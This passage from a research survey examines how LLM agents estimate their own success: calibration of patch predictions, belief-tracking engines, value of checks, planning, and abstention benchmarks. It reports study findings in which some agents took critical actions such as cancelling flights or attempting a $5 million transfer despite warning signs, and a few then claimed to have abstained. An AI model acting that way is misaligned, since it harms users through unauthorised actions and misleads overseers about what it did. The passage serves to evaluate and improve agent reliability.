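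The next table compares the two prompts. Its last two columns show how many percentage points the average estimate fell for patches that worked and for patches that did not.

| Model | ECE, ordinary | ECE, bug-finding | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, bug-finding | Fall for working patches | Fall for failed patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 11 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 5 | 18 |
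| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 8 | 16 |

Calibration improved for all three models, but any change that lowers an overconfident model's estimates will do that. The last two columns help to show whether the model also learned something about the patches. GPT's estimates fell by about the same amount whether the patch worked or not, so the prompt lowered its confidence without helping it tell working patches from failed ones. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell further for failed patches, as a real search for bugs should produce, but these differences could be due to chance (p = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude).

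If all the estimates are too high, arithmetic can lower them more cheaply than a second prompt. Kaddour and colleagues applied Platt scaling to GPT's ordinary estimates. This method replaces each estimate s with

1 / (1 + e^−(as + b))

where a and b are the two numbers that best fit a set of known outcomes. The ECE fell to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt.

The ECE of 0.01 is weak evidence that the adjusted estimates are useful. When estimates barely predict the outcome, the best-fitting curve moves nearly all of them close to the overall success rate, here 35 percent. The ECE is then near zero, but the estimates give almost no help in choosing which patches to review. Kaddour and colleagues also do not report fitting the curve on separate tasks, and a curve fitted to the same 100 tasks would be expected to match them. The curve could be badly off on a new project with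 a different success rate.

A bug search can add information about a particular patch, which rescaling can't. It costs an average of $0.52 per patch, compared with $0.23 for an ordinary review. The extra cost may be justified with Claude, and a team could then rescale the results as well, but this experiment gives no reason to pay it with GPT.

Asking several models would not have solved the problem, because they were usually wrong even when they agreed. Before starting work, the three models gave estimates that were all above or all below 50 percent for 87 percent of the tasks, but only 13 percent of these unanimous predictions were right. With the bug-finding prompt, the models agreed on 44 percent of the tasks and were right on 38 percent of those.

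### Giving the agent a recipe

In another experiment, extra information did reduce overestimation. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) had agents use specialist models for scientific tasks, such as estimating the distances of galaxies from images or predicting how RNA molecules fold. An agent had to find the right model, prepare the data and write the code to run the model.

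Wiedmann and colleagues gave agents one of four levels of information: nothing beyond the task, the name of the specialist model, instructions for loading and calling it, or a full recipe for the task. In half the conditions, the agent also had to predict its own score. They subtracted the actual score from the prediction, then divided the difference by the gap between the specialist model's score and the score of the agent's language model working alone. This measures how far an agent overestimates the quality of its result, which is different from a probability of success.

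Agents overestimated their scores on average. More information reduced the overestimate, and the full recipe reduced it most. But the recipe also made the agents much better at the tasks. On the galaxy task, only about 10 percent of completed runs clearly beat a trivial answer when agents had no extra information, while all completed runs did with the recipe. An agent that always expects to do well will look better calibrated once it does well, so the smaller overestimate doesn't show that the recipe improved the agents' judgement.

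Kaddour and colleagues found that seeing the patch did not help with ranking, which Wiedmann and colleagues did not measure, so the two results conflict less than they first seem to. Seeing the patch made little difference to average overestimation for GPT and Claude, but reduced it by 22 points for Gemini.

Another difference between the recipe and the patch is that the recipe comes from someone who knows how to do the task, so it gives the agent a standard to compare its work with. The same model writes and judges the patch, so a misunderstanding that led to a bad patch may also make it look right. Researchers could test this directly by giving Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers an independent description of what a correct patch must do and checking whether the AUROC rises.

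Stricter prompts to verify answers barely changed what agents did. The share of runs in which an agent compared its answer with some reference rose only from 19 to 22 percent, and about three quarters of the runs checked only the answer's format. Wiedmann and colleagues then gave two models a tool that scored the current answer against the true one. With the tool, Qwen3.5-122B's average overestimate on the three tasks where the specialist model was stronger fell from 9.3 to 0.2 percent of the gap. Few real tasks come with such a tool, but a set of examples with known answers could serve as a weaker substitute.

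### Measurements on newer models

The percentages from February 2026 no longer describe the leading models, and no one appears to have published a rerun of Kaddour and colleagues' experiment on newer ones. Later studies used different tasks and different methods of obtaining estimates, so they can't show how much a current model would overestimate its patches' chance of success on SWE-bench Pro.

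*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison. Its 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, rated their confidence after finishing general research tasks and airline customer-service tasks. Recent models were noticeably better calibrated. They were also generally better at telling their successes from their failures on the airline tasks, but not on the research tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

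On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which averages the two sets of tasks, the best-calibrated agent has an ECE of 0.07 and an AUROC of 0.75. The agent with the highest accuracy, 80 percent, has an AUROC of 0.54, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Some measured overconfidence comes from grading errors, like those of the robot checkers that reject finished work. Rabanser and colleagues excluded 24 of the 50 airline tasks for such errors. At a high reasoning setting, GPT-5.2 had an ECE of 0.32 on the original tasks, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)* page, and 0.19 on the corrected set, according to Princeton's page for that set. Its AUROC rose from 0.62 to 0.75. Faulty tests might also have inflated the gaps on SWE-bench Pro, but they would have had to reject more than half of GPT's correct patches to explain its whole gap.

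The next table compares stated confidence with results for models from the second half of 2026 and one slightly older model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Two of the studies are new to this report. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) asked models to predict their success on command-line tasks from the description alone. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) recorded confidence on a short quiz about charts.

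| Study | Model and task | Average confidence | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khaitan and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, open conjectures | 62% | 10% |
| Suvarna and colleagues | GLM-5.2, harder command-line tasks | about 77% | 62% |
| Suvarna and colleagues | GLM-5.2, easier command-line tasks | about 86% | 73% |
| Sánchez | Gemini 3.1 Pro, chart quiz | 98% | 84% |
| Sánchez | GPT-5.6 Sol, chart quiz | 98% | 97% |
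| Sánchez | Claude Fable 5, chart quiz | 89% | 97% |

Agents' confidence varies much less than their success rate. The gap between the two is very large on the conjectures and disappears or reverses on the easiest questions. Khaitan and colleagues' design exaggerates this, because their model listed only problems that it rated at 50 percent or more, and selecting the highest estimates tends to select overestimates. Even so, a small gap on easy tasks is weak evidence that a model can judge its own work. An agent that always answered "80 percent" would be 7 points too high where it succeeds 73 percent of the time and 45 points too high where it succeeds 35 percent.

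In an example from Suvarna and colleagues, GLM-5.2 and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88 percent chance of success on a task involving login tokens. GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts, while Qwen3.5-9B failed all 32 times.

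## Keeping track of what has not been observed

An agent that gives its work a 60 percent chance of being right may need to look something up, ask the user a question or stop, depending on which fact is in doubt. It cannot choose among these from the estimate alone, so some designs keep an explicit record of what the agent has not observed, with a probability for each possibility.

### Why a log is not a belief

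Most agents carry their knowledge forward as a text log of past actions and results. *Belief-State Engine* argues that such a log is no substitute for a belief, meaning an estimate of how likely each possible state is. In the tiger problem, an agent listens for a tiger behind one of two doors. Hearing "left, left, right" justifies the same belief as hearing "left, right, left", but a language model gets different text in the two cases, so it may act differently. The log also doesn't include a current estimate, so the model has to work one out again at every step.

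A complete log still contains everything needed to calculate the belief, so the argument is about how reliably models do the calculation. Experiments can test this.

The engine is a small program that does the calculation for the model. At each step:

1. It applies the belief update from the start of this report to the last action and the new observation, using tables of transition and observation probabilities.
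2. It writes the resulting probabilities into a fresh prompt, along with the available actions and their rewards. The prompt leaves out the log.
3. The model chooses an action.

### The tiger problem in two readings

As before, the reward is 10 for opening the safe door, -100 for opening the tiger's door and -1 for listening, and each reading is right 85 percent of the time. The table shows the belief the engine passes to the model and the expected reward for opening the right-hand door.

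| Readings so far | Belief that the tiger is on the left | Average reward for opening the right-hand door |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | −45 |
| Left | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| Left, left | 0.97 | +6.7 |
| Left, right | 0.50 | −45 |

Under the prompt, the model should choose the action with the highest expected immediate reward. Listening has a reward of −1, which is better than the expected reward of opening a door until the belief passes 0.90. The agent should therefore listen again after one reading and open the door after two matching readings. If the second reading contradicts the first, the belief returns to its starting value.

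### What the experiments tested

The researchers ran three agents built on GPT-4o through the same 40 games. Each game began with one reading.

| What the agent saw | Games won | Average number of further listens |
|---|---|---|
| Latest reading only | 32 | 0 |
| Latest reading and its own written summary of its belief | 32 | 0 |
| Exact probabilities from the engine | 38 | 1.45 |

The two agents without the engine opened a door immediately in every game, although the rewards in their prompts meant that doing so would lose on average. The agent with the engine usually waited for more evidence. But a gap of six games in 40 could be chance, and when the researchers repeated the setup with 25 games, the agent with the engine won only 21, or 84 percent. An agent that followed the instruction exactly would win 97 percent after an average of about 1.7 further listens. In the repeat, the agent averaged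 1.28, so it probably opened some doors too early despite having the right probabilities.

Neither of the agents used for comparison read a log. In ReAct, a standard design, the agent works from a growing log of its thoughts, actions and observations. The abstract lists ReAct among the agents compared, but the researchers did not run it because of the cost. The experiment therefore does not test the paper's main argument. A log of this game would also contain only two or three readings, which a model could easily count.

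In a larger test, the agent had to find and attack vulnerable machines in a simulated six-machine network, using scans that were sometimes wrong. The average score was 7.9 with the written summary, −2.8 with the engine and −5.4 with only the latest scan, but the scores varied too much for any of these differences to be reliable.

### Wrong probabilities and missing states

In both experiments, the engine took its probabilities from the simulator's specification, so they were exactly right. For a real refund tool, someone would have to estimate how often it replies "OK" after a silent failure, for instance by comparing past replies with the database. *Belief-State Engine* suggests learning the probabilities from data or treating them as further unknowns, and acknowledges that none of its guarantees hold if the model of the environment is wrong.

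In the tiger problem, using the wrong accuracy for the readings can turn an expected gain into a loss. Suppose the readings are right only 65 percent of the time, but the engine is still set to 85 percent. After two readings of "left", it gives the model a probability of 0.97 that the tiger is on the left, instead of the correct 0.78. Based on the engine's figure, opening the right-hand door would gain 6.7 on average, but it actually loses 14.7. The engine reports the probability to four decimal places, which makes it look more trustworthy than it is.

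A missing state can be harder to notice. The engine divides all the probability among the states on its list, so if the true state is not listed, the belief settles on a false one. Suppose the microphone might be stuck and report "left" wherever the tiger is. An engine that lists only "tiger on the left" and "tiger on the right" becomes practically certain of the first after 20 readings of "left". If the list also includes a stuck microphone, with a starting probability of 1 percent, the engine's belief that the tiger is on the left rises to about 0.96 after two readings but falls to 0.83 after 20, because a working microphone would almost certainly have reported "right" at least once by then.

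The engine flags an observation that its tables make impossible. A microphone stuck on "left" would never trigger the flag, because "left" is possible every time. A developer could add a catch-all state for "something else is wrong", but would still have to decide how likely each observation is in that state.

The list of states also grows quickly with the number of things to track. If each machine is either vulnerable or secure, six machines have 64 possible combinations and 30 have more than a billion. Approximate methods can handle larger problems, but nobody can list every possible condition of a company's files. An explicit belief is most practical for a few important facts, such as whether a payment went through.

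### What a check is worth

Once an agent has a belief, it can calculate whether a check is worth making. The value of the information is the expected loss from acting now minus the expected loss from acting after seeing the result. If making the check adds a loss of 1 unit, it is worthwhile when it reduces the expected loss from acting by more than 1 unit.

In the refund example, after the tool replied "OK", the agent put the probability that the refund had worked at 0.87. Suppose the penalty is 20 units for wrongly telling a customer that the money is on its way, 2 for passing the case to a human, and 1 for a lookup.

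- *Without the lookup*, the agent announces the refund and is wrong 13.3 percent of the time. The expected loss is 0.133 × 20, or 2.65.
- *With the lookup*, the agent announces the refund if it finds the record and otherwise passes the case on. It finds no record 17.3 percent of the time, which costs 0.173 × 2, or 0.35. In another 0.27 percent of cases it finds a record although the refund failed, which costs 0.05. The expected loss is 0.40.

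The lookup prevents a loss of 2.25 units and uses 1, so the agent should make it. If a false announcement caused a loss of only 10 units, the lookup would prevent a loss of slightly less than 1 unit, and the agent should skip it. A lookup also has no value if no result would change what the agent does next, however few units it uses.

The calculation is only as accurate as the belief it uses. An agent that underestimates how often silent failures produce an "OK" might hold a belief of 0.99 instead of 0.87. It would then put the expected loss from announcing the refund at about 0.25 and conclude that a lookup costing 1 was not worthwhile. Overconfidence can therefore lead an agent to skip checks as well as make false reports.

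### Long plans and short plans

An agent that cannot see everything also has to decide how far ahead to plan. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared two approaches in *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*. Agents with long plans filled in missing facts with assumptions, planned all the way to the goal, and replanned when the environment rejected an action. Agents with short plans relied only on what they had observed, so they planned as far as the next unexplored room, looked around and planned again.

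In one set of 100 problems, the agent had to collect a coin from a known room in a nine-room building without knowing how the rooms were connected. In another, it had to move an object between rooms in a simulated house. The table shows averages per problem. The coin results are averaged over DeepSeek-Flash, Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, and the household results over DeepSeek-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B.

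| Task and type of plan | Failed attempts | Model calls | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin, long plans | 2.80 | 3.79 | 99–100% |
| Coin, long plans with statistics about the rooms | 1.53 | 2.53 | 100% |
| Coin, short plans | 0.04 | 4.37 | 100% |
| Household, long plans | 2.75 | 3.74 | 98–100% |
| Household, short plans | 0.74 | 5.79 | 100% |

Nearly every agent eventually reached the goal, so a success rate would not show how the approaches differed. In the coin tasks without statistics, long plans saved about 0.6 model calls per problem but led to almost 2.8 more failed moves. They would be worthwhile only if avoiding a model call mattered nearly five times as much as avoiding a failed move. In the household tasks, where a model can guess that a teapot is more likely to be in the dining room than the bedroom, long plans led to about one extra failed move for each call saved.

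A failed move in these simulators does no harm, because the agent stays where it is and learns something. A few extra model calls are worth making when a mistake could do harm, such as sending a payment to the wrong account.

The statistics made long plans much more efficient. They included an 86 percent chance that room 2 lay directly east of room 1. But Huang and colleagues gave them only to the agents with long plans, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of having the information from the benefit of committing to a long plan. The statistics were also exactly right for the test problems, which real background knowledge rarely is.

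In another version of the experiment, the model wrote a formal description of the environment, and a conventional planning program worked out the route. This puts the agent's assumptions in writing, but the model still has to update them, and the models often did this badly. DeepSeek-Flash failed 1.59 times per coin problem with short plans, and 1.52 of those failures occurred because it recorded its own location incorrectly, usually by copying its starting room and never changing it.

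Gemini-3-Flash sometimes relied on the statistics over its own observations. With long plans, failures that contradicted a connection it had already observed rose from 0.47 to 0.79 per problem when it had the statistics. In some cases, it restored a likely connection after observing that the connection did not exist, even though the evidence was in view. A correct belief update would have reduced that connection's probability to zero.

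When the model planned directly, starting with long plans and switching to short ones after repeated failures was a fairly good compromise. On the coin tasks with statistics, agents that did this averaged 1.05 failed attempts and 2.87 calls. They had about a third fewer failed attempts than agents that used long plans throughout, and made about a third of a call more on average.

### Stopping when information is missing

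Sometimes an agent should not act until someone gives it more information. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents recognise this, using 263 pairs of tasks in simulated services. In one task of each pair, the agent should do as the user asks. The other task differs in one detail that makes acting wrong or unjustified, such as a missing parameter, a broken tool or conflicting records. In one example, the user wants a briefing based on the approved 2024 version of a policy document, but the official registry lists the 2025 version as the approved one.

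To pass the altered task, the agent must end with an explicit refusal or a request for clarification, without having taken the critical action. An agent that expresses doubt but still takes that action has not abstained, and neither has one that silently stops halfway. A program checks the log for critical actions, and a language model judges the final message. Tasks that ask only for information have no critical action, so the language model alone decides.

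This rule matters because a warning often comes too late. When they had to cancel a user's flight and book another, several agents cancelled the flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Even if they reported the problem honestly in their closing messages, the user no longer had a flight.

The best of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed both tasks in 59.5 percent of pairs, and the average was 45.7 percent. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero on this measure. On average, the models passed 80.6 percent of the tasks where they should act and 59.1 percent of those where they should not. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were not tested. The next table shows how runs ended on the tasks where the agent should not act.

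| What the agent did | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Refused or asked, without taking a critical action | 59.9% |
| Took no critical action, but did not refuse or ask | 17.8% |
| Went ahead | 19.7% |
| Took a critical action and also claimed to have abstained | 2.6% |

A benchmark that scored only the closing message would count the last group as cautious. GPT-5.1 behaved like this group in about one in ten tasks that involved changing data.

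In some tasks, the warning sign that the agent should stop appeared only while it was working. In 74 percent of the failures on those tasks, the agent had already received the sign in a tool result and continued anyway, so more lookups would probably not have helped. In the other 26 percent, the agent had not yet seen the sign, and another lookup might have revealed it.

The agents also took little account of how much harm a mistake could do. The value-of-information calculation implies that an agent should be more cautious before changing data than before writing a report, because the possible loss is usually greater. But the judge classified 63.0 percent of replies as refusals when the task involved changing data and 62.0 percent when it did not. In one task, three models tried to transfer $5 million, and the transfers failed only because the balance in the simulated account was too low.

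### Deciding when to ask the user

An agent that is unsure also needs to know whom or what to consult. A lookup can show whether a shirt is in stock, but only the user can say what colour it should be. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) therefore had agents give separate scores at each step for their confidence that the next action would help and their uncertainty about the request. The uncertainty score ran from 0 for a fully specified request to 1 for one missing critical details, and agents had to ask for clarification if it was 0.5 or more.

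Neither number measures doubt about the hidden state of the environment. An agent could be sure of what the user wants and what to do next, and still wrongly believe its last action worked.

Matsnev tested the method with five models on shopping and household tasks, after removing details from half the requests. For example, "put a mug on the desk" might become "put a mug somewhere". The results are F1 scores, which combine the share of the agent's questions that were necessary with the share of vague requests it asked about. A perfect score is 1.

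| Method | F1, shopping | F1, household | Correct decisions, shopping | Correct decisions, household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One confidence number | 0.18 | 0.39 | 32% | 58% |
| One confidence number, kept in the agent's history | 0.21 | 0.50 | 29% | 63% |
| Separate numbers for action and request | 0.46 | 0.68 | 49% | 68% |
| Always ask | 0.67 | 0.67 | 50% | 50% |

The last row was calculated rather than measured in an experiment. It shows that separating the numbers helped, but that the scores are less impressive than they look. On the shopping tasks, the agents decided when to ask no better than a coin toss would. On the household tasks, their F1 score only matched that of an agent that always asks, although they got more decisions right because they asked fewer unnecessary questions.

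The prompts also differed in how directly they instructed the agent to ask. Only the method with separate numbers had a fixed rule for asking, so some of its advantage may come from that rule rather than from separating the numbers.

Estimating more kinds of uncertainty may also distract agents from the task. Across all the tests, average task success fell from 28.6 percent when agents gave one uncertainty estimate to 27.0 percent when they gave two. That drop is small enough to be chance, but GPT-5.1's success on simulated websites fell from 32.1 to 19.2 percent. Matsnev found runs in which the agent spent most of its reasoning on whether the request was clear and little on what to do.

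The best threshold for asking varies widely between models. When Matsnev raised it from 0.5 to 0.75 on the household tasks, DeepSeek-v3.2-exp's F1 score rose from 0.72 to 0.88, while GPT-5.1's fell from 0.64 to 0.07 because it almost stopped asking. A stated uncertainty of 0.6 evidently means different things for different models, so a developer would need to set each model's threshold using requests already known to be clear or vague.
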